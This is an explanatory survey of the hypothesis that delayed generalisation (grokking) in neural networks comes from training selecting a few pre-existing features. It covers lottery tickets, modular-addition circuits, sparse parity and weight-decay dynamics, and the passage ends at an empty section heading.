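# Sparse subset selection as an explanation of delayed generalisation in neural networks

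## What delayed generalisation is and how it is studied

In grokking, or delayed generalisation, a neural network reaches near-perfect accuracy on its training examples early but fails on new examples until it has trained for much longer on the same data. Explanations of grokking disagree about what changes inside the network during this delay. The selection hypothesis holds that the network already has usable features, where a feature is any function of the input that some part of the network computes, and that training strengthens a few of them and weakens the rest. A rival view holds that the features do not yet exist and that training builds them during the delay. Another attributes grokking to a decrease in the overall size of the network's parameters, which continues until a general solution replaces a memorised one.

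A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training starts from random weights, which gradient descent then changes step by step in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of error on the training set. Researchers hold back other examples as a test set, which many grokking papers call the validation set.

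### The 2022 experiments

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the pattern in *Grokking* and named it grokking. They trained small transformers, the network design behind current language models, to complete tables of operations of the form a ∘ b = c. Each number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4. The network trained on a random part of the table and had to fill in the rest.

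Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of all equations in the training set. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until step 100,000 and took close to 1,000,000 steps to catch up. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, so by that measure the network was getting worse while test accuracy barely moved.

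A long delay depends on a small training set. On another of their tasks, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when they trained on about 25 to 30 per cent of the table, each percentage point of data removed lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rise more or less together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on 1,882 of the 9,409 possible sums modulo 97 because larger fractions remove the delay. But for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues saw no generalisation within their step limit, even when they trained on 95 per cent of the equations.

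Weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight a little at each training step, had the largest effect of the training changes they tried. In its usual form the update reads

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × gradient,

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. Most of their runs used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, which removes a thousandth of every weight per step; a weight that the gradient left alone would halve in about 700 steps. Adding weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most of the alternatives.

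The million-step division run grokked without weight decay, which Power and colleagues left out to show how late generalisation can begin. Later evidence on whether grokking needs weight decay is mixed. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reported that their transformers did not grok modular addition without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, meaning a constraint that discourages needlessly complicated solutions. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, obtained grokking on the same task from a two-layer network with plain gradient descent and no regularisation. In his runs, regularisation made grokking happen sooner and with less data. A negative result also depends on how long the network is trained. The main runs of Nanda and colleagues lasted 40,000 passes through the training set, far short of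 the million steps of the 2022 division run.

### Measuring the delay

The delay is the number of training steps between the memorisation step, when training accuracy first passes a chosen threshold, and the generalisation step, when test accuracy first passes its own. In the preprint *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) set the thresholds at 99 per cent for training and 98 per cent for testing, and counted the delay as zero when test accuracy reached its threshold first. They chose the lower threshold for testing because some runs hovered just above 98 per cent for a long time and they did not want to count those as grokking. Another preprint, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), also measures the delay as a number of steps. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) instead defines it as the ratio of the generalisation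 step to the memorisation step.

In the 2022 division run, the delay is large both as a difference (nearly a million steps) and as a ratio (about 1,000). But the two measures can disagree about which of two networks has the longer delay. If one network memorises at step 100 and generalises at step 1,000, while another memorises at step 10,000 and generalises at step 20,000, the first has the larger ratio (10 against 2) and the second has the larger difference (10,000 steps against 900). An intervention that speeds up all of training by the same factor shortens the difference but leaves the ratio unchanged, so a claim to have shortened the delay needs to include both the memorisation step and the generalisation step.

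The delay can also be absent for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the rule. Song and Ye trained small transformers of different sizes on modular division and found that the smaller ones generalised at once, even when their estimated storage capacity exceeded what was needed to memorise the training set. A consistent delay appeared at roughly the size where the network could fit the same number of random labels about as fast as it could learn division. The match was a correlation with a systematic offset, and Song and Ye measured the two speeds in separate runs.

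"Memorisation" is a loose name for the early phase, because a network can already generalise a little during it. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained a transformer on addition and found test accuracy above chance well before grokking. This accuracy matched the share of test sums that appeared in the training set with their two numbers swapped. The network had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a, and little else. On division, where order matters, accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

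### Modular addition

Modular addition is the task of predicting the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p, usually a prime. With p = 7, for example, 5 and 4 give 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. Adding b is like moving b places round a clock with p positions. There are only p² possible pairs, so a network can memorise the ones it is trained on, and testing it on all the others takes little compute.

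The great attraction of the task is that researchers know what a trained network computes. Nanda and colleagues took apart a one-layer transformer trained on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113, which had fitted its training set quickly and generalised after about 10,000 passes. Its method rests on waves. Write w = 2πk/p for a whole number k, the frequency; a wave of frequency k goes through k full cycles as its input runs from 0 to p. The network first turns the inputs into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). It then combines them by the angle-addition identities:

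cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For every candidate answer c, the output layer applies the same kind of identity once more:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score of c is the sum of these cosines over the frequencies in use. When c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, every angle is a whole number of turns, and every cosine equals 1. For any other c the waves fall out of step and partly cancel. The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7, with frequencies 1 and 2, gives these scores:

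| Candidate c | Wave with k = 1 | Wave with k = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One wave alone gives the right answer the highest score, but by only 0.38 over its neighbours; adding the second wave raises the lead to 1.60. Several waves are needed far more at p = 113, where the wave with k = 1 separates the right answer from the next number by less than 0.002. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with 55 + 71 modulo 113, which equals 13: a cosine is nearly flat at its top, so wrong answers close to 13 score almost as well until faster waves sharpen the peak.

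Nanda and colleagues examined a transformer that relied on five of 56 possible frequencies. Removing any one of the five from its output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent. They also tracked these frequencies through training to look for progress that doesn't show in the accuracy curves.

Other networks reach a similar solution in a slightly different way. Gromov wrote the weights by hand for a two-layer network whose neurons square their input. Squaring cos(wa) + cos(wb) produces the wanted term, cos(w(a + b)), along with several others. Each neuron's waves can be shifted so that the unwanted terms cancel across many neurons while the wanted one adds up. Gradient descent arrived at approximately the same weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a preprint by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports the same pattern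 in a network of 512 ReLU neurons trained on the complete table for p = 23. Every neuron settled on a single frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11 available frequencies. The idea that a few features suffice therefore fits the transformer as a whole, but only individual neurons in the two-layer network.

Results on addition carry over to multiplication and division. Every nonzero number modulo a prime p is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. Multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo p is therefore the same task as addition modulo p − 1 under different labels for a network that receives only bare symbols, as Power and colleagues pointed out. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, reports that a transformer trained on multiplication uses the wave method on the exponents.

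### Sparse parity

In the sparse parity task the input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k hidden entries, with k much smaller than n. The positions of those entries stay the same for all examples. Take n = 8 and k = 3, with positions 2, 5 and 7 hidden, and the string

+1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, +1.

The entries at positions 2, 5 and 7 are all −1, so their product, which is the label, is −1. Changing the fifth entry to +1 would change the label to +1, but changing the sixth would not affect it. In general, the label is −1 when an odd number of the hidden entries are −1, and +1 otherwise.

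The task is hard because any wrong set of positions, even a partly correct one, predicts the label no better than chance, as *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains. Multiplying only the entries at positions 2 and 5, for example, gives the right label exactly half the time, since the missing seventh entry is as often +1 as −1. Yet in principle, few examples are needed to identify the right set. In the version that Merrill and colleagues used, with n = 40 and k = 3, there are 9,880 possible sets, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so two dozen would almost always leave only the right set. Their training set had 1,000. The difficulty is in searching for the right set, which makes the task a natural test for a hypothesis about selection.

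Whether sparse parity shows grokking depends on the set-up. Barak and colleagues mostly trained their networks on fresh examples at every step. These networks went through long plateaus and then suddenly succeeded, but this is not a delay in the sense defined above, because there was no fixed training set to memorise. They did see grokking when they limited the number of examples. Merrill and colleagues saw it with their 1,000 examples and a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. Truong and colleagues measured no delay in any of 15 runs on sparse parity.

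### Subnetworks, masks and lottery tickets

Much of the evidence on selection comes from removing parts of networks. A subnetwork is what remains of a network after some of its neurons or connections are removed. A mask records which connections are kept, with a one for each connection kept and a zero for each one removed. The usual way to make a mask is pruning by weight size, which removes the connections whose weights have the smallest absolute values. For example, pruning half of a network with the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.01 would give the mask 1, 0, 1, 0. The weight norm, usually the square root of the sum of the squared weights, would fall only from 0.986 to 0.985. Pruning of this kind is therefore very different from weight decay, which scales down all the weights in proportion instead of deleting those that contribute least to the norm.

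Pruned networks were long thought hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, argued that the trouble lay in the starting weights. According to their hypothesis, a large network with random weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that, trained alone from those same weights, reaches at least the accuracy of the whole network in no more steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket; "lottery ticket" is now the common name. The procedure for finding one has four parts:

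1. Train the whole network from random weights, and keep a copy of those weights.
2. Prune the smallest of the trained weights, which gives a mask.
3. Reset every surviving weight to its value in the copy.
4. Retrain the subnetwork with the mask fixed.

Repeating the cycle and pruning a little each time finds smaller tickets than pruning heavily once. On a network of 266,000 weights for recognising handwritten digits, a ticket with 21 per cent of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38 per cent sooner than the full network, and with slightly higher accuracy. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask and drew new random weights. At the same size, the ticket with its original weights learned 2.5 times as fast as the redrawn version, so the pattern of connections alone could not account for the result. Some later work resets the weights to their values from early in training instead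 of their initial values.

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialised subset of the weights even without pruning. This resembles the selection hypothesis, and they labelled it untested. Their procedure cannot settle whether the conjecture is true, because the mask comes from a network that has already finished training. It therefore provides information about the solution at the start of retraining, which the original run lacked.

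A stronger claim is that some subnetworks of a random network, called strong lottery tickets, perform well without any training of the weights. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces this claim to Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), who froze the random weights, gave every connection a score, adjusted the scores and kept the highest-scoring connections. This method uses labelled examples only to choose the mask, whereas in the original hypothesis the mask sets the starting point for training and the surviving weights still have to change. Malach and colleagues (2020) were the first to prove that strong tickets exist, for random networks much larger than the network they imitate. Later proofs reduced the extra size required to a logarithmic factor.

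## The view that training selects features the network already has

Frankle and Carbin's conjecture that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialised part of the network soon circulated in a simpler and stronger form. *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) uses Daniel Kokotajlo's wording, in which at random initialisation "there is a sub-network that is already decent at the task", and in training "that sub-network is reinforced and all other sub-networks are dampened". The post is about neural networks in general. Applied to grokking, this would mean that the general solution is in the network from the start but is too weak to affect its answers. The network would memorise the training set first, the general solution would keep gaining strength, and test accuracy would rise once that solution outweighed the rest of the network.

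The pruning experiments support a weaker claim, since a winning ticket still has to be trained. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021), a review of the experiments, points out that "decent" may also be a low standard. Zhou and colleagues (2019) found masks that let an untrained network recognise handwritten digits. The review gives their accuracy as 80 per cent, while *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Arike, 2023) gives it as up to 86 per cent. Both figures are far above chance (10 per cent) but below the 88 per cent of a linear classifier, which has no hidden neurons. Zhou and colleagues reached 95.3 per cent only by training the mask itself.

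### Candidates in the tangent space

Wentworth kept the idea of selection but replaced the subnetworks with a different set of candidates. Write θ₀ for the list of all the initial weights, Δθ for the total change that training makes to them, and f(x, θ) for the network's output on input x. As long as the change is small,

f(x, θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∇f(x, θ₀).

Here ∇f(x, θ₀) is a list of derivatives, one for each weight, which give how much the output on x would change per unit change in that weight. Each derivative is a function of the input, and the initial weights fix all of these functions. Δθ only sets how much of each one to add. Wentworth calls the set of functions that the right-hand side can produce the parameter tangent space, and every function in it is a "ticket".

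Treating the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights as features gives training more to select from than the neurons' outputs. Suppose a neuron contributes a · ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) to the network's output. The derivative with respect to a is the neuron's own output. The derivative with respect to w₁ is a · x₁ when the neuron is active and zero otherwise. The candidates therefore include x₁ restricted to inputs that activate this neuron, which no neuron in the network computes.

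On this account, training solves a set of linear equations, one for each training example. A large network has more weights than examples, so many different changes to the weights (Δθ) solve them all. Gradient descent discards the candidates that don't match the data and picks more or less at random from the rest. Wentworth bases this step on work by Mingard and colleagues. The account depends on the observation that the weights of very large networks change very little during training, which keeps the linear approximation accurate.

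This version does not explain the delay. A network that has memorised its training set already matches the data, so a random choice among matching candidates would not make it switch to another. Something else, such as weight decay, would have to favour the candidate that generalises.

The accuracy of the approximation is disputed. Arike describes a direct test, proposed by Vanessa Kosoy, that compares the best function in the tangent space of a random network with the result of ordinary training. A reply under Wentworth's post said that researchers had already made this comparison, mostly on easy tasks, and that the linearised models generally did slightly worse. It also noted that such models cannot explain feature learning, because the functions that individual neurons compute never change. A later comment under Arike's post cited a substantially larger gap, even for plain layered networks.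 Researchers call linearised training "lazy training", and the view that features are built during the delay treats it as only the first stage.

### What has to exist at the start

Commenters on Wentworth's post debated whether a random network must contain a "dog-detecting neuron" before gradient descent can select one. Wentworth thought so, because if no neuron responds to dogs, no gradient would strengthen one for that purpose. But Wentworth also found such a neuron implausible, because the number of possible functions grows faster than exponentially with the size of the input, and no network is large enough to contain most of them by chance. Very simple features, such as edge detectors, might well be present.

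This difference can be estimated using the small networks that Bebchuk and Shavit trained in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (preprint, May 2026). The networks had to detect whether all the inputs in any of several groups of four were on. One useful feature for a group is a neuron whose four combined weights from that group are all positive. If the signs are random, about one neuron in 16 has all four right and four in 16 have exactly one wrong. A layer of 32 neurons would then start with about two exact features and eight near misses for each group. A feature that needed the right sign on 40 weights would appear in about one neuron in a trillion.

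Bebchuk and Shavit found something close to selection in their networks. Places in the network that began near a useful pattern either settled into it or lost it during training, and these losses were concentrated on neurons that already carried many other patterns. But after a network was pruned and retrained, the same kind of pattern often appeared on a different neuron, so the initial weights did not determine where each feature would end up. They studied small networks that compute logical formulas, and leave open whether the findings extend to larger ones.

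Other participants in the 2021 discussion wanted to require less than a single dog-detecting neuron. One suggested a weighted combination of neurons in the same layer, which gradient descent could find easily by adjusting the output weights. Wentworth's revision allows any combination of the derivatives in ∇f, across all layers. The weakest requirement proposed was that pruning the network can expose a dog detector. The proofs about strong lottery tickets show that this is easy to satisfy.

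Wentworth rejected this last standard because pruning changes what the remaining neurons compute. If every pair of neurons were joined by many parallel connections, with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a mask could produce almost any total weight between any two neurons, and so almost any circuit, but it would be odd to credit the unpruned network with all of them. Bebchuk and Shavit saw the effect of pruning in one run, when they took a mask that kept 25 per cent of the trained weights and applied it to the initial weights. Removing the other 75 per cent created many useful patterns, and accuracy reached 0.856 before any retraining. The same mask lowered the trained network's accuracy from 0.978 to 0.725. An untrained subnetwork that performs well is therefore weak evidence that the whole network was computing the same thing before the mask was applied.

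In its most general form, given in a comment on *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, the view is that initialisation fixes a set of candidate models, and training strengthens one and weakens the others instead of building one step by step. The candidates need not be subnetworks. In Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, they are all possible computer programs, and the method gives more weight to those that predict the data. The comment contrasts this with biological evolution, which took a long time to build complex structures. But if the candidates include every setting of the weights, any successful training run counts as selection. The hypothesis is informative only when the candidates are few enough, or simple enough, that a run could end outside the set.

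### Why some parts would gain on the rest

The selection view also has to explain why the right part of the network grows faster than the others. One proposal, which Arike reports from Neel Nanda's writing on grokking, is that the parts of a circuit make one another more useful. The example is a two-part circuit in language models that continues repeated text. One attention head, a component that moves information between positions, records which word came before each word. A second head uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict what followed it. Neither head helps without the other, so it is hard to see how gradient descent could begin to build either. But if a random network already has a head that attends vaguely to earlier words, a second head is slightly useful from the start. As each head improves, the gradient on the other grows, and performance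 rises suddenly.

Arike cautions that the explanation depends on Frankle and Carbin's conjecture being true, not just the hypothesis they tested. Arike also cautions that Nanda considered other explanations, so sudden improvement is not evidence for this one. Arike passes on a test from Daniel Filan, which compares the subnetworks that survive ordinary training and pruning with those that a mask search finds without training the weights. If the two were almost identical, Arike would count that as very strong evidence for the conjecture.

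In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss a similar process for any circuit that has begun to form. In Dmitry's account, the gradients towards many possible circuits are noisy at first and largely cancel. Once one circuit has a slight lead, the gradient has a clear direction, and that circuit grows faster until it is complete. Dmitry suggests that memorising a single example takes a much smaller circuit, perhaps the equivalent of one weight, which training can switch on quickly. That would explain why memorisation usually comes first.

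Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis: gradient descent prefers general circuits*, proposed a different advantage for general circuits. Each training example reinforces the circuits that answer it correctly, so a circuit that works on many examples gets more reinforcement than one that stores a single example. Updates for all the other examples tend to degrade the circuit that stores only one, and weight decay degrades it further.

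Let the score for the right answer on example i be g + mᵢ, where g is the strength of a general part that helps on all n examples and mᵢ is the strength of a part that helps only on example i. If every example contributes equally, the gradient on g is n times the gradient on each mᵢ. Weight decay is proportional to size, so it balances the gradients when g = n × mᵢ. With 1,000 examples, the general part would supply 99.9 per cent of every score. But g would also grow 1,000 times as fast from the first step, so the network would never memorise first. More frequent reinforcement can explain which solution prevails, but a delay requires the general part to start out incomplete or very weak.

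Pope argues that shallow circuits form more easily, then merge over several rounds into more general ones. Partway through this process, a network learning multiplication modulo p might use the ordinary product x × y, which is correct whenever it is smaller than p. The process is closer to building circuits than to selecting them, and Pope compares it to evolution.

Rohin Shah, whose earlier explanation Pope had criticised, objected in the comments. Shah had proposed that the network memorises, wanders until it finds the general solution, and then quickly becomes confident in it. Pope had argued that the rise was too slow for this, since it took about 770,000 steps in the 2022 division run and looks abrupt only because the step axis is logarithmic. Shah replied that gradients are tiny after memorisation, so even a network that had found the solution would change slowly. Shah also thought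 that most networks probably learn by gradual merging, and that this produces smooth curves. Grokking would then need a separate explanation, perhaps that in these tasks there is nothing useful to learn between memorising and the true rule.

Shah's account predicted that raising the learning rate once test accuracy began to rise would speed up the rest of the rise. The first result seemed to support this. When Tom Lieberum raised the rate tenfold on modular addition, that stage shrank from about 1,700 steps to about 150. In Pope's runs, however, a fiftyfold increase after memorisation sped up convergence, while a tenfold increase prevented it. Lieberum found that no increase helped on permutations. On modular division, a fivefold higher rate worked well from the start of training but destroyed the progress when introduced at the onset of grokking. Shah gave up the prediction. The runs didn't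 confirm Pope's hypothesis either, since Pope thought that faster convergence would support neither account. Pope suggested deleting the most influential neurons at successive stages to see whether the damage spread to more and more answers, but acknowledged that this would not show why general circuits had taken over.

### Selecting and building in one formula

For a network with one hidden layer, the difference between selecting and building can be written down. Its output is a weighted sum of features,

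f(x) = a₁φ₁(x) + a₂φ₂(x) + … + a_Mφ_M(x),

where φⱼ(x) is the output of neuron j, which depends on its incoming weights, and aⱼ is its outgoing weight. For a small change in the weights,

Δf(x) ≈ Σ Δaⱼ φⱼ(x) + Σ aⱼ Δφⱼ(x).

The first sum describes selection, in which the features stay the same and their shares in the output change. The second describes building, in which the features φⱼ themselves change shape. Scaling a feature up doesn't count as building, because doubling all the incoming weights of a ReLU neuron has the same effect on the output as doubling its outgoing weight.

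Even so, one training run can count as selection or building depending on the chosen unit. He et al. write the incoming weights of each neuron in their modular addition network as a sum of waves of all frequencies. During training, one wave comes to dominate each neuron. This is building at the level of neurons, because the neuron's output has changed shape, but selection at the level of frequencies, because one of the original waves has grown and the others have faded. In Wentworth's version, even the second sum counts as selection while the changes are small, because every Δφⱼ is then a combination of derivatives fixed at the start.

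The studies in the following sections use four different units. Experiments on sparse parity look for a small group of neurons that comes to dominate the network's output. *Feature Purification* (2020), a theoretical study of image classifiers, also starts from neurons but combines the two processes. At random initialisation, some neurons start closer to a particular feature than others, and training then moves them away from their initial weights towards that feature. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) selects connections using masks. Removing a connection into a neuron changes what that neuron computes, so a mask on connections can contribute to both sums. He and colleagues analyse frequencies. The 2026 preprint *Grokking as a Subspace Search* uses subspaces, each consisting of all the combinations of a few fixed functions. For modular addition, these functions are the cosine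 and sine of one frequency, and the subspace can be calculated from the table of answers before training.

### Four claims

The selection hypothesis combines four claims, each of which could be false while others are true:

1. The useful features are present early, before test accuracy rises.
2. The general solution needs only a few of them.
3. Choosing the right features is enough, without building new ones.
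4. The time spent choosing them is the delay.

A feature that is "present early" may exist at initialisation, as in Kokotajlo's picture, or only by the end of memorisation. In the second, weaker sense, the network may build the feature during memorisation. In the 2022 division run, such a feature would still have existed for 99.9 per cent of the run. Work on lottery tickets suggests that the distinction matters. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that pruned subnetworks reach full accuracy only once training has become stable, meaning that different random orders of the data lead to essentially the same solution. Small networks for recognising digits were stable at initialisation, but large image networks became stable only after some training.

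Frequencies are present at initialisation by definition, because any list of p numbers is a sum of waves. A useful test must check whether the right waves are already stronger than the others, or whether the network's output already depends on them. He and colleagues report that in their grokking run, all the frequencies in a neuron were still growing during memorisation, at different rates, and that weight decay later removed the weaker ones. The frequencies were present in both senses, but the network could not yet use them to answer new sums.

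The rival views are also compatible with a general solution that needs few features. Training could build a few features from scratch, or weight decay could favour a compact solution whatever its origin. A small set of surviving neurons is therefore evidence for selection only if those neurons already computed something useful before they came to dominate the network's output.

In the preprint *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) challenge the claim that selection is enough. They trained networks with four hidden neurons to imitate another network of the same size, and kept the initial weights of the runs that succeeded. They then added a fifth neuron with random weights and trained again. Only about 65 per cent of these runs succeeded, whereas all of them should have if a good subnetwork were sufficient. All neurons share one error signal,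 so the extra neuron changes the gradients that the other four receive.

Martinelli and colleagues also tested whether larger networks succeed because they contain more tickets. A layer of eight neurons contains 70 different groups of four, so if each group were an independent attempt, failure should become extremely rare as layers widen. The measured failure rate fell far more slowly than that. They propose instead that extra neurons open new directions in which gradient descent can escape from poor solutions. Their experiments concern success and failure in general, not delayed generalisation, and they accept that trainable subnetworks exist. But the results rule out a simple account in which the right subnetwork develops as it would alone while the rest fades.

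*Grokking as a Subspace Search* states the claim about time most directly, proposing as a hypothesis to test that "the grokking delay is a search for the right subspace" and that generalisation begins when the network finds it. Kaarel and Dmitry discuss two possibilities. The circuit might be in the weights from the start and grow exponentially until its effect becomes visible, or training might change the weights at random until a tiny version of the circuit appears, and only then strengthen it. Much of the delay is a search only in the second case. He and colleagues' analysis of networks with small initial weights, trained on the complete addition table, suggests the first, because the initial size and alignment of the waves determine which frequency will dominate each neuron. If this also holds during grokking, the features are chosen before training begins, and the delay is the time the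 chosen features need to grow and the others to fade.

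## How small early advantages can pick out a few features

If the useful features are present before training begins, something in training must turn small differences between them into large ones. Plain gradient descent does this when a feature's effect on the output depends on a product of weights, because the size of one weight then scales the gradient on another. The simplest example is a linear model,

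f(x) = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ, with cᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

Training adjusts the u's and v's, which determine the coefficients c. Lyu, Jin and colleagues use this model as one of their main examples in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023). The model's features are the fixed inputs xᵢ, so training can only select among them.

### Growth in proportion to size

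Let gᵢ be minus the derivative of the loss with respect to cᵢ, so that gᵢ is positive when a larger coefficient would reduce the error. A small change in uᵢ changes cᵢ by 2uᵢ times as much. For very small training steps, the chain rule therefore gives

duᵢ/dt = 2gᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = −2gᵢvᵢ,

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. While gᵢ is steady, uᵢ grows exponentially, as uᵢ(0) × e^(2gᵢt), and vᵢ shrinks at the same rate.

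Suppose every u and v starts at 0.001, which makes every coefficient zero. A coefficient with g = 1 reaches size 1 when e^(2t) = 1,000, at about t = 3.45. By then, a coefficient with g = 0.5 has u ≈ 0.032 and a size of about 0.001, so a twofold difference in gradient has produced a thousandfold difference in size. If training adjusted the coefficients directly, each would grow by g per unit of time, and the second would be half the size of the first.

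How strongly the model selects depends on the starting size. The table follows the same two coefficients from different starting values, using the exact formula c = u(0)² × (e^(4gt) − e^(−4gt)):

| Starting value of u and v | Time for the first coefficient to reach 1 | Second coefficient at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.000001 |
| 0.001 | 3.45 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.486 |
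| 10 | 0.00125 | 0.500 |

If u starts at a large value such as 10, it only has to rise to about 10.025 for the coefficient to reach 1. The growth rate hardly changes over such a small range, so the model behaves like an ordinary linear model, which is called lazy training.

A single training example shows how this affects generalisation. Suppose the true rule is f(x) = x₁ and the example is x = (1, 0.5) with label 1. Any coefficients with c₁ + 0.5c₂ = 1 fit it, and with squared error the gradient on c₁ is always twice the gradient on c₂. Training from u = v = 10 ends at about c = (0.8, 0.4), which fits the example but predicts 0.4 for the new input (0, 1), where the right answer is 0. Training from u = v = 0.001 ends at about c = (0.9995, 0.001), which is close to the true coefficients (1, 0).

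Starting from small values gives a sparse solution, but it does not produce grokking. Training error stays high until c₁ has grown, then falls together with the error on new inputs. Runs on sparse parity with fresh examples at every step show a similar plateau and drop. Generalisation is delayed only if the model first fits the training set in some other way.

### A large start with weak weight decay

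Weight decay can supply the second phase. It changes the equation for u to

duᵢ/dt = 2gᵢuᵢ − λuᵢ,

and adds the same term, −λvᵢ, to the equation for v. For a given coefficient c, the sum u² + v² is smallest when either u or v is zero, and it then equals |c|. Weight decay on the u's and v's therefore acts in the long run as a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, known as an L1 penalty, which favours sparse solutions. In the example, (0.8, 0.4) has a sum of 1.2 and (1, 0) has a sum of 1.

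With u = v = 10 at the start and λ = 0.001, the model fits its one training example within about 0.01 units of time. The gradients then almost vanish, and u and v shrink slowly towards a size at which growth in proportion to size matters again. The prediction for (0, 1) changes as follows:

| Time | Prediction for (0, 1), where the right answer is 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 2,300 | 0.39 |
| 4,600 | 0.10 |
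| 6,900 | 0.01 |

Without any gradient, u would start at α and reach 1 at time (log α)/λ, which is 2,300 here. A larger α lengthens the plateau before that point without changing what happens after it, so the later fall takes up a smaller share of the run.

Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They place the transition near

t = (log α)/λ,

or (log α)/(ηλ) training steps when the learning rate is η. They make four main assumptions:

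- Multiplying all the weights by a number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, and the output is a smooth function of the weights. Smoothness excludes ReLU networks.
- The initial weights are α times a fixed list of numbers, and the initial output is zero for every input.
- The derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at the start (the tangent-space features of Wentworth's account) are rich enough to fit the training set.
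- Training takes infinitely small steps, and λ shrinks as a power of α while α grows without limit.

According to the theorem, a network trained on a classification task behaves shortly before the transition like a linear classifier on those initial derivatives. Among the linear classifiers that fit the training set, it matches the one with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance between the training examples and the boundary between the classes. The weights have shrunk a great deal by then, but nearly in proportion, so their direction has hardly changed. Shortly after the transition, the network comes close to weights that satisfy the first-order conditions for the largest margin it can achieve for its weight norm. Weights can satisfy these conditions without achieving that margin. In the model with squared coefficients, the largest margin corresponds to the solution that an L1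 penalty favours, but the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches it.

In one experiment, a model with 100,000 inputs, three of which determined the label, quickly fitted its 256 training examples but reached 100 per cent test accuracy only after a long delay. Lyu and colleagues derive bounds for this task that explain why the early solution generalises so much worse than the later, sparse one. The number of examples needed grows like 3 × 100,000 for the early solution, but only like 3² × log(100,000), or about 100, for the sparse one.

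In another of their experiments, a model filled in a 97 by 97 multiplication table from 5 per cent of its entries. Here the sparse solution is a table built from a single row pattern and a single column pattern. With α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the formula predicts that test loss will drop after about 230,000 steps. The model fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, and its test loss dropped after about a million, so the estimate is too low by a factor of about four. An error of this size is reasonable because the formula becomes exact only for very large α.

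Lyu and colleagues also trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97, a case their theorem does not cover. Larger initial weights and weaker weight decay both delayed the rise in test accuracy. Without weight decay, the network still generalised eventually, but gradually.

A sparse solution can be the wrong one. When Lyu and colleagues generated labels from a rule that used many inputs at once, with a wide gap between the two classes, the same model first reached 100 per cent test accuracy and then dropped to nearly 50 per cent. They call this "misgrokking". The late phase of training moves towards solutions with a small weight norm, whether or not they generalise.

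This model satisfies most of the selection hypothesis by construction, since its features exist from the start and selecting a few of them is enough. But the formula for the delay has no term for the number of candidate features. The delay is the time the weights take to shrink, so a model can select features during the delay without the search determining how long the delay lasts.

### Penalising the coefficients directly

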